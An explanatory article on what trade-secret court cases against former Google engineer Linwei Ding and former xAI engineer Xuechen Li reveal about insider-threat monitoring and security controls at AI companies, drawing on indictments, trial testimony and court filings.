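# What Court Cases over Stolen AI Trade Secrets Reveal about Security inside AI Companies

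## Why does a trade-secret case put a company's security on the public record?

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. AI companies have many trade secrets, including source code, chip designs, training methods and the models themselves. When a company believes that an employee has taken trade secrets, it can sue, or federal prosecutors can bring charges. Either way, most of the court's file is open to the public. The file often includes an account of how the company's internal security worked on a particular occasion and where it failed, which AI companies seldom publish.

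For example, shortly before a summit on AI safety in Britain, Google DeepMind (2023), Google's AI laboratory, published a description of its safety practices. It wrote that Google's security staff kept up "24/7/365 monitoring" of the company's products and systems, and that one team dealt specifically with threats from insiders. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that a Google engineer named Linwei Ding had already copied confidential files out of the company's network over nearly a year, ending that May. Google discovered those uploads about nine weeks after the statement. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, prosecutors alleged that Ding got past Google's data loss prevention software, which monitors and logs file transfers out of the network, by pasting text into Apple's Notes app and turning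 the notes into PDFs.

Both accounts can be true, since Google may well have watched its network around the clock and still missed a man pasting text into a notes app. But no one could have inferred that gap from the 2023 statement alone. The files described chips and data-centre software, so the case is not evidence that anyone could have taken an AI model.

### Why outsiders can rarely check

Ding was an insider, meaning an employee, contractor or recent leaver who has, or had, authorised access to an organisation's systems. Moving data out of those systems without permission is called exfiltration. At a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the most worrying loss would be the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats this as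 a safety risk because a thief may be able to remove the model's safeguards and use any dangerous abilities they block.

Google's document is an example of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on managing severe risks, including how it protects model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, the research group that proposed such policies in 2023, lists twelve developers that have one. The policies are written in general terms. For models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, Google recommends Security Level 2+, which takes a level from a scale devised by the think tank RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced outside attackers. Those measures "may include" dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks and round-the-clock incident response. A reader cannot tell from this wording which of them exist or whether they have ever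 caught anyone. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, criticizes the framework more broadly for still relying on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

Some of this vagueness is sensible, because a company that publishes exactly what its monitoring logs also tells thieves what it doesn't log. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many security details should stay confidential, and conclude that transparency alone cannot earn well-founded trust. They note that most outside assessors work from public information and public products. When developers do give assessors inside access, they usually do so under private contracts, and they can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes.

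Brundage and colleagues propose audits by independent experts who have deep access to non-public information, including security practices. They describe four levels of assurance and judge that the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

A court already has some of the powers such an auditor would want. It can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff answer questions under oath. It uses these powers to settle a dispute between two parties, not to inform the public about AI security. The facts that emerge are incidental disclosures, which become public because they are needed in a case.

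### What the owner has to show

Under 18 U.S.C. § 1839(3) (U.S. Code, 2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information, in any form, can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have "taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must derive independent economic value, actual or potential, from not being generally known or readily ascertainable.

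Juries in California get a slightly longer version. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction from the committee that drafts them for federal courts in the western states, splits the definition into three findings: that the information is actually secret, that its owner took reasonable measures, and that it has value because it is secret. The instruction also allows for facts that an employee merely memorised, provided they meet the same definition. (No data loss prevention system logs what leaves in somebody's head.)

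A trade-secret case brings a company's security into court because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. If the owner didn't, someone who copied the company's files may not be guilty of stealing a trade secret. *1127. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, an archived page from the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, treats trade-secret status as an element of the crime. The court therefore has to consider the victim's own security, however strict or lenient judges are about what counts as reasonable.

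### How the facts come out

The accuser has to describe, at the start of the case, how the company protected its secrets. In the Ding indictment, prosecutors described Google's protections in seven paragraphs, covering measures from cameras at the doors and two-factor login to confidentiality agreements and staff training. Well-advised companies prepare for this. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, advises AI companies to limit each employee to the data the job requires, check logs when someone leaves and demand sworn exit certificates. This is decent security advice, and it also covers much of what a company will need to describe in a future complaint.

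The accuser must then explain how the information left. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant acted knowingly and without authorisation, and concealment is good evidence of that. But describing how he avoided a monitoring system also shows what the system missed. When prosecutors alleged that the Apple Notes method helped Ding "evade immediate detection by Google", they were offering evidence of a guilty mind and also disclosing a gap in Google's monitoring. Allegations like this are probably the source of the most useful facts, since Google had no reason of its own to publicise the gap.

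The accused also gains by showing that the protections were weak, because the theft charge fails if the jury agrees that they fell short of reasonable. Defence lawyers therefore look for weaknesses in the company's security. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued at the close of the trial that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that Google's labelling system made no sense. A company would be unlikely to volunteer the 160,000 figure in a safety framework.

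Finally, the people who run the company's security have to testify under oath and face cross-examination. In *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*, Eslinger (2026) reported a Google security manager's testimony that Ding's cutting and pasting removed information identifying Google as the author. The indictment had described the steps of Ding's method, and the testimony helps explain why it worked, since it suggests that the monitoring relied at least partly on those identifying marks. Such a witness has an interest in making the thief look clever rather than the system look poor, but lying risks a perjury charge, and the cross-examining lawyer may have the company's internal documents.

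So the owner has a motive to overstate its security, and the accused to understate it. A reader gets two accounts with opposite biases, which is much better than one. But this doesn't help expose weaknesses that neither side needs to mention. In a dispute over chip designs, for example, nobody has to explain how the company protects its model weights.

### The three legal routes

Federal law offers three routes, and all of them use the definition in § 1839.

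Theft of trade secrets is a federal crime (18 U.S.C. § 1832). Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the information was a trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, and that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received it without authorisation. They must also prove that the defendant meant the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and that he intended to injure the owner or knew that the theft would. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison for each count.

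Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) covers the same acts, and again only the government can bring the charge. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an instrumentality or agent of one, instead of proving the intended economic benefit and the injury to the owner. The maximum sentence rises to fifteen years. Courthouse News reported that Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, ruled before the trial that the foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, though the word "espionage" might suggest otherwise.

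The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 created the civil claim (18 U.S.C. § 1836), which the owner brings without a prosecutor. The owner must show that, more likely than not, it had a trade secret and the defendant misappropriated it. Misappropriation broadly means acquiring the secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent, while knowing or having reason to know that this was wrong. The owner can ask for damages and for an order forbidding use of the secret. IPWatchdog's *Definition of a 'Trade Secret' Under the DTSA* (2016) predicted that courts would at first look to the older criminal cases to interpret the definition, so rulings about reasonable measures in one kind of case can influence the other.

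Whether the case is civil or criminal affects how much becomes public. In a civil suit, the company's lawyers choose what to include in the complaint and can settle before anyone testifies. In a prosecution, the government drafts the charges, and the company is a witness that cannot drop the case.

### How much weight each document can bear

A trade-secret case produces documents over months or years. Some deserve much more trust than others, but a newspaper may quote any of them in the same way. The table lists them from least to most trustworthy.

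| Document | Who produces it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Lawyers for one side | That side's argument, plus any evidence attached |
| Complaint or indictment | The owner's lawyers, an investigator under oath, or a grand jury | Allegations; an investigator's oath adds some weight |
| Testimony and exhibits | Witnesses under oath; logs, emails and other records | Specific facts about how a control worked or failed |
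| Sentence | The judge | Facts the judge finds when fixing the penalty, on a lower standard of proof than a criminal verdict |
| Verdict | The jury | That one side proved, or failed to prove, the legal elements |
| Judge's order after a trial | The judge, with reasons | What the tested evidence was enough to establish |

Prosecutors' allegations can change during a case. When they first charged Ding in March 2024, they alleged four counts of theft and more than 500 files. By February 2025, they alleged fourteen counts and more than 1,000 files. A grand jury hears only the prosecution's side, and the U.S. Department of Justice ended its announcement of the first charges with the reminder that an indictment "is merely an allegation".

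Even so, an awkward detail in a complaint is usually better evidence about security than a flattering one. An accuser has a legal incentive to praise the owner's protections, but admitting that the company noticed a year of copying only months after it ended does not help the accuser's case.

Motions often combine facts that anyone can check with arguments that a judge has yet to accept. MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026) quotes a motion in which Ding's lawyers wrote that the jury had found 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets unproved. A reader can check that count against the verdict form. Their conclusion that the evidence was too thin to convict on anything was an argument, and Judge Chhabria rejected it for the theft counts in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding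 loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

A verdict firmly settles a narrow question about a company's security. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts. Information is a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it, so the jurors must have accepted that Google did so for at least some of the documents. It is unknown whether they thought the labelling sensible or the monitoring effective, because nobody asked them and juries do not give reasons.

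A judge can also overturn a jury's verdict. In August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He held that no rational jury could have found, beyond reasonable doubt, that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stand, and Ding is appealing. The acquittal does very little to change what the case reveals about Google's security, because it was based on Ding's intent and does not weaken the testimony about how he got the files out.

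The stage of a case matters more than the judge's tone in determining how much an order establishes about a company's security. If a defendant asks for dismissal at the outset, the judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. The order can therefore recite pages of allegations without finding that any of them are true. A ruling on a preliminary injunction, which is a temporary order made before trial, usually rests on written declarations and perhaps a short hearing, so the judge's findings are provisional. After a jury trial, the judge asks whether the evidence could support the verdict. If a judge tries the case without a jury, the order contains outright findings of fact, which are the firmest statements about a company's security that a trial court can supply.

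## What did the Ding case show about Google's controls?

Ding pleaded not guilty, so Google's security staff had to explain under oath how he had got the files out. Their testimony showed that Google had logged his uploads for almost a year without noticing them, and searched the logs only after someone outside the company reported what he had been doing in Beijing.

### The uploads

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. He mainly worked on making graphics chips (GPUs) run efficiently. He also worked on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs itself, according to The Wire China, a news magazine that published the fullest account of the trial. From his first day he kept notes in Apple's Notes app on his company laptop. Many contained text and screenshots from Moma, Google's internal website, but one summarised a self-help book.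 The defence relied heavily on this habit, arguing that Ding had only wanted to remember the work he had done.

The uploads began on 21 May 2022, when Ding converted 129 notes into PDFs and put them in a personal Google Drive account. He did the same in June and July, bringing the total to nearly 600 documents. Prosecutors later alleged that 55 of these were trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), he uploaded a second batch around the time he founded his own company in 2023. The uploads ended on 2 May 2023.

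Ding had been talking to a Chinese recruiter since August 2020. In the month of the first upload he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and in June the company offered him a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800). He accepted and kept his job at Google. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that he spent almost five months in China, from October 2022 to March 2023, and took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had left Rongshu and was running his own start-up, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either company.

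The government's count of the files doubled between the two indictments. The final count was 1,255 documents, with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. (Bloomberg Government's report of the opening statements gives 14,000 as the number of files, but that appears to be the page count.) Prosecutors presented 105 of the documents, about one in twelve, to the jury as trade secrets.

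Ding made at least one more upload before Google noticed anything. He had applied to MiraclePlus, a start-up programme in Beijing, which asked for a video of his product. On 19 August 2023, The Wire China reports, he uploaded a video from his work computer to his personal account and set it so that anyone with the link could watch. Google's activity logs showed a MiraclePlus executive opening it three days later. Prosecutors said the product in the video was Google's. If they were right, an outside investor watched a demonstration of Google's technology more than four months before Google found out about the files.

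MiraclePlus also wanted references. Prosecutors alleged that Ding set up an email account in the name of a Google vice president he had never met, used it to agree to a reference call, and then downloaded a voice changer onto his work laptop. It is unclear whether the call took place.

### What Google noticed by itself

On 24 November 2023 Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors on a stage in Beijing. On one slide he said that Zhisuan had developed Google's computing platform and proposed to replicate and upgrade it for China. The next day MiraclePlus published a write-up with a biography that mentioned his work at Google.

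On 2 December, still in China, Ding uploaded another 66 files from his work computer to a second personal account. Google noticed within six days, but it seems to have worried more about recruitment than about chip secrets. According to The Wire China, some of the files contained information about Google employees, and security staff suspected that Ding was about to change jobs and take colleagues with him.

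Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, called Ding by video on 8 December, at 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that Ding was in a very dark room, looked slightly dishevelled and did not seem to be in the office. Ding said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work at Google. He denied having another job or looking for one.

Fuller then had Ding sign a "self-deletion affidavit" stating that he had searched all his devices and accounts for non-public information from his job and had permanently destroyed every copy. Fuller closed the case while the other files, more than a thousand, were still in the first account.

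What Ding did next is the strongest reason to think that this inquiry mattered. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so the download came after he had signed a statement that no copies existed. Google's monitoring of its corporate network could hardly have caught it, because the files went from a personal account to a personal computer. (The account was on Google's own consumer service, as it happens, but customers would rightly object if Google searched their files to investigate its staff. The FBI got a warrant.)

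### The tip

On 14 December Ding booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. His resignation email gave 5 January as his last day. The Wire China reports that Google's logs recorded him trying to open a series of internal documents on 28 December, including some he did not have permission to see.

That night someone outside Google, whose identity is not public, told the company about the Beijing presentation. Within an hour Google had suspended Ding's network access. Its investigators went through his activity logs and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Many of the file names matched Google's internal codenames for its most advanced AI chips, so the investigators must have recognized the material quickly.

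Google suspended Ding's access the day before it locked his laptop, according to logs shown at trial, though the indictment mentions both steps in a single sentence. At 7:30 the morning after the suspension, Ding entered the Sunnyvale campus on a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in to the network. Half an hour later he was deleting thousands of PDFs from the laptop and emptying the trash. He also deleted the voice changer. Google locked the laptop half an hour after that, and he left the campus.

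Ding still had his company laptop overnight and for part of the morning after Google suspected him of theft, and he used it to destroy evidence. This didn't help him much, because the logs recorded the deletions and copies remained in his cloud account, but a more careful thief might have used the time better. Google did not collect the laptop and phone from his house until 4 January.

Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January. Agents broke down Ding's front door at six the next morning, a day before his flight.

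### The charges and the trial

The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), filed that March, charged Ding with four counts of theft. The counts covered specifications for two versions of the TPU, for Google's GPU systems, and for the software that assigns work to the chips. In February 2025 prosecutors reorganised the case into seven categories of secrets and charged Ding with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each category.

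The trial opened on 12 January 2026 and lasted eleven days. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding "stole, cheated, and lied" to get more than his own knowledge and experience could have earned him. Ding's lawyers said that Google and the government were turning a company's employment rules into criminal law. The jurors took about three hours to convict him.

### What Google had and what happened

Prosecutors described Google's protections in the first indictment and repeated the description almost word for word eleven months later, although the rest of the case had grown a great deal. They presumably got the description from Google. The table compares it with what Google's investigation and the trial revealed.

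| Control | What prosecutors said Google had | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer monitoring | Software that monitored and logged "certain data transfers", including uploads to Google Drive | The logs recorded the uploads of 2022–23, but nobody noticed them; Google did notice 66 files in December 2023 |
| Location checks | An alert when an account connects from one place and the employee's badge is scanned in another; reduced network access from China | Google did not flag the mismatch in December 2023, and Ding uploaded files while in China |
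| Badge access | Badge readers at front entrances and cameras on most building entry points | A colleague scanned Ding's badge on three days; investigators found this on camera footage about three weeks later |
| Access limited by job | Only employees whose duties related to the secrets could open them | Disputed; the defence said that more than 160,000 people could open many of the documents |
| Confidentiality labels | Not among the listed protections | The defence said that Google labelled some documents wrongly and others not at all |
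| Internal inquiry | Automated tools and human analysts who regularly assessed the data for malicious activity | The investigator accepted a signed statement and closed the case |

Most of the middle column describes how the controls were supposed to work. For instance, prosecutors wrote that a location mismatch "would" produce an alert, but did not say whether Ding's mismatch produced one. An indictment can therefore describe a control accurately even if the control failed in that case.

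### Why the monitoring missed the uploads

Google's witnesses gave two reasons, one of which was the volume of data. A logging system called Santa captures about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, according to The Wire China. The software that tracks uploads and downloads records about 6 million events a day.

The other was Ding's cutting and pasting, which, as Matt Linton of Google's security team testified, removed context that the monitoring relied on.

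Nobody can look at 6 million events a day, so software has to choose which ones a person sees, and it is less likely to choose a file without the usual context. At 6 million a day, Google would have recorded about 2 billion transfers between Ding's first upload and the last of the series in May 2023. If each of the 1,255 documents counts as one event, they made up less than one in a million of those transfers. This weakens the argument that Google should obviously have spotted them.

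Still, volume is a weaker excuse than it sounds, because Ding did not spread the uploads evenly. He sent 129 files from one laptop to one personal account on a single day. Software that counted each employee's uploads to personal accounts could have flagged that without knowing what was in the files. Two possible explanations, neither very reassuring, are that Google had such a rule but set the threshold too high, or that its employees send so much to personal accounts that 129 files is unremarkable.

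Google missed 129 files in May 2022 but noticed 66 in December 2023, which is also odd. It may have improved its monitoring in the meantime. Or Ding may not have used the Notes app the second time, since prosecutors described that method only for the first account. In that case, the monitoring worked on ordinary files but failed on files that had been through the app.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Judge Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". He was explaining why the evidence did not prove a plan to help China, not assessing Google's security. But the theft went unnoticed for a year, and missing a feeble theft for that long reflects worse on Google's monitoring than missing an ingenious one would.

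Prosecutors said Ding meant to evade the monitoring, while the defence said he had always taken notes this way. Linton's explanation of the copying's effect would be true on either account. The defence's version is arguably more worrying for Google, since it would mean that an employee had got past the monitoring by accident, through a habit that many of his colleagues might share.

### Location checks and borrowed badges

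Before leaving for China, Ding gave his badge to an intern and asked her to scan it from time to time. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that she did so on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023. Fuller called Ding on 8 December and got the impression that he was not in the office.

Google had built its "Impossible Location Signal" for almost exactly this situation. Prosecutors wrote in the indictment that the system would notify Google's security team if, for example, an employee's account connected from one location while their badge was scanned at another. The Wire China reports that Google should have known from the laptop's internet address that Ding was in China, but failed to flag the discrepancy. It isn't clear whether the system never produced an alert or nobody acted on one. A missing alert would be a technical fault, while an ignored one would suggest that the security team had more alerts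 than it could handle, which would be harder to fix.

The intern testified that after Google introduced a return-to-office policy in 2023, it was not uncommon for employees to scan badges for one another. She had an obvious reason to say so, since she had done it herself. But if she was right, employees who wanted to work from home had been adding false scans to the records that the location check relied on. Some of those scans would have set off the same alert as a spy's. Analysts who had repeatedly traced such alerts to people avoiding the office might have been slower to investigate the next one.

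Google also automatically limited network access for employees travelling to certain countries, including China. Yet Ding uploaded files from Google's network to a personal account while he was there. Either the limits still allowed such uploads, or Google's systems had not detected that he was in China. In the second case, the location checks and the travel restrictions may have failed for the same reason.

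Ding had earlier spent almost five months in China, during the period of the uploads. Google told employees to report remote work from abroad. Prosecutors alleged that Ding hid his work for Rongshu, but not that he failed to report this trip, so Google may well have known where he was.

### Who could open the files?

In both indictments, prosecutors alleged that Google restricted the trade secrets to a subset of employees whose duties related to the subject. But the defence said more than 160,000 employees and contractors had access to many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government.

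The two accounts can be partly reconciled. The defence's claim covered "many" of the 105 documents, not all, so Google may have restricted the rest. Some restrictions certainly existed, because Ding ran into them on 28 December. Neither account is evidence, since one comes from a charging document and the other from a closing speech. But the defence's claim is probably closer to the truth for a good part of the documents, because it is much more specific and the lawyers made it in front of prosecutors who had every reason to correct a false number.

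Ding would have had access under either arrangement. Prosecutors accepted that his job entitled him to see confidential information about the data centres' hardware, their software and the AI models that ran on them. The 160,000 figure is therefore less useful for explaining how he got the files than for estimating how many other people could have done the same. If the defence was right, Google was relying on monitoring with the weaknesses described above to watch a very large number of people.

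The jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents they considered stolen trade secrets. They accepted only fifteen of 112, by the defence's count in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026). They may have rejected some documents because many people had access to them, but they may also have been persuaded by the defence's argument that Google had already published much of the technology in patents.

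Ding's lawyers criticised how Google labelled its documents. Lora Krsulich told the jury that Google had marked an image of a cartoon "Confidential", and Grant Fondo said in his closing speech that "no one seemed to know what the system was". They were arguing for their client, and any company with millions of documents will mislabel some. But mislabelling matters for security, because employees who see "Confidential" on cartoons will take it less seriously on chip designs.

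Ding himself seems to have understood that the documents were confidential. In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell the company's engineers about Moma, and asked whether any confidentiality requirements applied. According to messages prosecutors showed the jury, Ding replied that the documents were subject to such requirements, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job.

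Ding gave a looser definition of "confidential" when FBI agents interviewed him on the day of the search. He said he thought it meant confidential from competitors, and that he took the notes only for his career. The judge excluded the interview because the agents had not read him his rights. The jury never heard his statements, but they became public through the court file.

Every Google employee also signed an agreement not to keep confidential documents after leaving and not to take other work that conflicted with Google's business. Ding signed his in February 2019. Such agreements are useful in court, but they don't stop employees who are willing to break them.

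### The inquiry that stopped too soon

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese economic espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific" and called the case a big failure. He was not a witness, so nobody cross-examined him, and he spoke after the verdict, when all the warning signs had been laid out in order. "Horrific" seems too harsh for the transfer monitoring, but it is easier to defend as a description of what happened on 8 December.

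By then Google knew that Ding had moved 66 files to a personal account, so it had only one employee to check rather than many thousands. When investigators searched his network history three weeks later, they found the earlier uploads at once. The same search on 8 December would presumably have found them too, before Ding downloaded the secrets to his own computer and before he booked his flight.

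Fuller's approach had some merit. He was investigating what appeared to be an employee preparing to change jobs, which must be one of the most common problems for investigators at a large company, and most people who send themselves work files are probably not stealing chip designs. The affidavit also proved useful later, because a signed false statement is good evidence of guilty intent. But Google could not use it to confirm that the files were gone, because only Ding had checked.

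Google therefore detected only the 66 files on its own. It learned of Ding's company from the tip, nearly five weeks after MiraclePlus published his biography, and as a result discovered the earlier uploads and the borrowed badge.

Google might have found the theft even without the tip. Ding had resigned only two days earlier and still had a week to work. Many companies check departing employees' recent activity before their last day, and such a check might have turned up the uploads. But a check that covered only the last few months would have missed them, and Ding planned to fly out two days after he left the company.

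### What the files were worth

The expert witnesses disagreed about how much damage the theft could have done. Prosecutors told the jury that, according to their experts, the documents would have let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that Google had taken more than ten years to build. Steve Novak, a chip engineer who testified for the defence, said that nobody could use them to copy Google's data-centre technology. Novak accepted that some of the information would be valuable to competitors (Miller, 2026, *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*).

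These opinions differ more in tone than in substance, because a document can save an engineer months of work without being a blueprint for the whole system. Krsulich's comparison of the documents to single pieces of a complex puzzle is fair, but Ding had taken more than a thousand of them and had helped to build part of the original system. A trade secret doesn't have to be a complete design, so Novak's concession probably hurt the defence more than his main point helped it.

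Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding passed the documents to anyone, or even that he opened them after uploading them. They argued that he uploaded more files when potential investors in China wanted more technical detail. In April 2023 a consultant told Ding that one investment firm had turned Rongshu down because the pitch left out too many technical points, and he uploaded the second batch of files in the same period. The timing fits the prosecutors' argument but doesn't show that he used the files.

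If Google escaped serious harm, it was because of a tip from a stranger and an FBI search the day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing, not because of its own controls. By late December, he already had the documents on his own computer and had a plane ticket.

### The acquittal and the sentence

In June 2025, well before the trial, Chhabria refused to dismiss the espionage charges but said the claim that Ding was trying to benefit China, rather than himself, "seems dubious", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

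Chhabria's main difficulty was with the timing of the evidence. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023. Their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn and winter, when he met a state-owned company and applied to a government talent programme. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October, according to Courthouse News.

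Prosecutors answered that a reasonable jury could find Ding had conceived the plan as early as May 2022. They also argued that his download of the files in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Fondo, for the defence, said prosecutors could have fixed this "with a few sentences" at trial.

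Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August. He wrote that there was no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the Chinese government, or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. According to MLex, he thought the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, quotes him calling it "the rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element. The acquittal came less than seven months after the jury's verdict, which an FBI official had celebrated in January as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

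The government can appeal, because a win would restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reported that prosecutors had not announced plans to appeal.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison for the thefts, far below the maximum, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution for its losses. Reports differ on the fine, probably because of a misplaced zero. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000. The lower figure is a little more likely because Miller had covered the case since the trial.

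On 19 October 2026, with Ding's appeal still pending, the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four investment entities under a 2022 law against significant thefts of American trade secrets. All four entities, listed in IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), have Qiji Chuangtan, the Chinese name of MiraclePlus, in their names. The State Department noted that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan its seed funding in return for a stake. Beijing strongly objected to the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The August acquittal did not prevent the sanctions, since the 2022 law concerns the theft of trade secrets, not espionage.

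## What did xAI's lawsuits show about its own security?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, has described its security controls mostly in its lawyers' court filings, whereas Google's staff had to explain theirs to a jury. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking confidential files. A month later it sued OpenAI, which had offered him a job. By xAI's account, its staff found the copying in their own logs after 17 days, but Li had already left by then, and the company had taken his word that he had kept nothing. Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads, and needed a tip to do so.

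### What Li allegedly took

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers, and helped to develop and train Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) states that he had access to components "across the entirety of xAI's technology stack", and in the next paragraph describes his access as "restricted and controlled". Both descriptions may be accurate, since an early engineer at a small company might well work on everything. But if he can still access every part of the system, the restrictions do little to limit what he can take.

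xAI was vague about the files. It listed model weights, training data, tuning methods and system prompts among its trade secrets, but described what Li took only as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with better features than ChatGPT's. It accused him of stealing its "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe (1)* (2025). The law firm Beck Reed Riden gives more detail in *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. In that version xAI alleged that Li uploaded all of Grok's source code to his personal accounts on iCloud, Apple's storage service, and GitHub, a site where programmers keep code.

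Source code contains the instructions for training and running a model, but not the weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. Someone who had only the code would still need chips, data and a long training run to produce anything like Grok. xAI did not specifically allege in its complaint against Li that he took the weights, so the complaint is not evidence that anyone copied them. But the lack of an allegation is not very reassuring, because an engineer who trained the model and worked across the whole system quite possibly could have accessed them.

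### From the copying to the court order

The dates below come from xAI's complaint, apart from the last, which is the date of the judge's order.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the copying |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Li receives more than $4.7 million from a sale of xAI shares | – |
| 25 July | Li receives another $2.2 million, and copies files from his work laptop to personal storage | 0 |
| 28 July | Li resigns | 3 |
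| 1 August | On his last day, Li certifies that he has returned all xAI documents | 7 |
| 11 August | xAI finds the copying and sends Li a demand letter; Li changes the password on the account | 17 |
| 14–15 August | Li meets xAI, with his lawyer present, and admits the copying in a handwritten statement | 20–21 |
| 18 August | Li agrees to a forensic search of his devices and accounts | 24 |
| 19 August | Li's planned start date at OpenAI | 25 |
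| 28 August | xAI sues Li | 34 |
| 2 September | A judge orders Li to surrender his devices and accounts | 39 |

xAI had helped to arrange both share sales. It wrote that it agreed to the second because it valued Li's work and wanted to keep him. The sales look suspicious in hindsight, but plenty of employees sell shares when they get the chance, and a security team that treated every seller as a suspect would waste most of its time.

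### The protections xAI listed

xAI had to show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, and its lawyers produced a long list. They described security training for all staff, background checks, a dedicated security team, a written policy, and laptops with regular software updates and full disk encryption. Employees who handled sensitive data had extra training and a test. xAI also used NIST 800-171, a US government standard for contractors that hold sensitive information, as its baseline. It said it had achieved SOC 2 Type II compliance, for which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time.

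Few of these measures would stop an employee in Li's position. Disk encryption protects the files on a lost laptop, but not when the laptop's user has logged in and is uploading them. A background check on a new Stanford PhD would probably have found nothing, and a lack of training presumably wasn't why Li copied the files.

The list omits the control that mattered most. Seven pages later, xAI explained that its staff caught Li's upload during a regular review of logs from software meant to detect and block exfiltration. The software evidently didn't block this upload. xAI may have set it only to keep logs, or Li may have evaded it, since xAI alleged that he renamed and compressed the files first. Compression can hide a file's contents from software that scans for confidential material, much as Ding's pasting removed the context that Google's monitoring relied on.

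xAI also alleged that Li deleted his browser history and system logs. Its staff could still see the upload, so the monitoring software probably kept its records somewhere he couldn't reach. This is the best evidence in xAI's favour, if its account is right.

### Why nobody checked before he left

Seventeen days is fast compared with how long Google took, but Li could have passed the files to anyone within an hour. He was still an xAI employee for the first week, including four days after he resigned. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk advise AI companies to check the logs when someone leaves, and a check during those four days would probably have caught him before he left.

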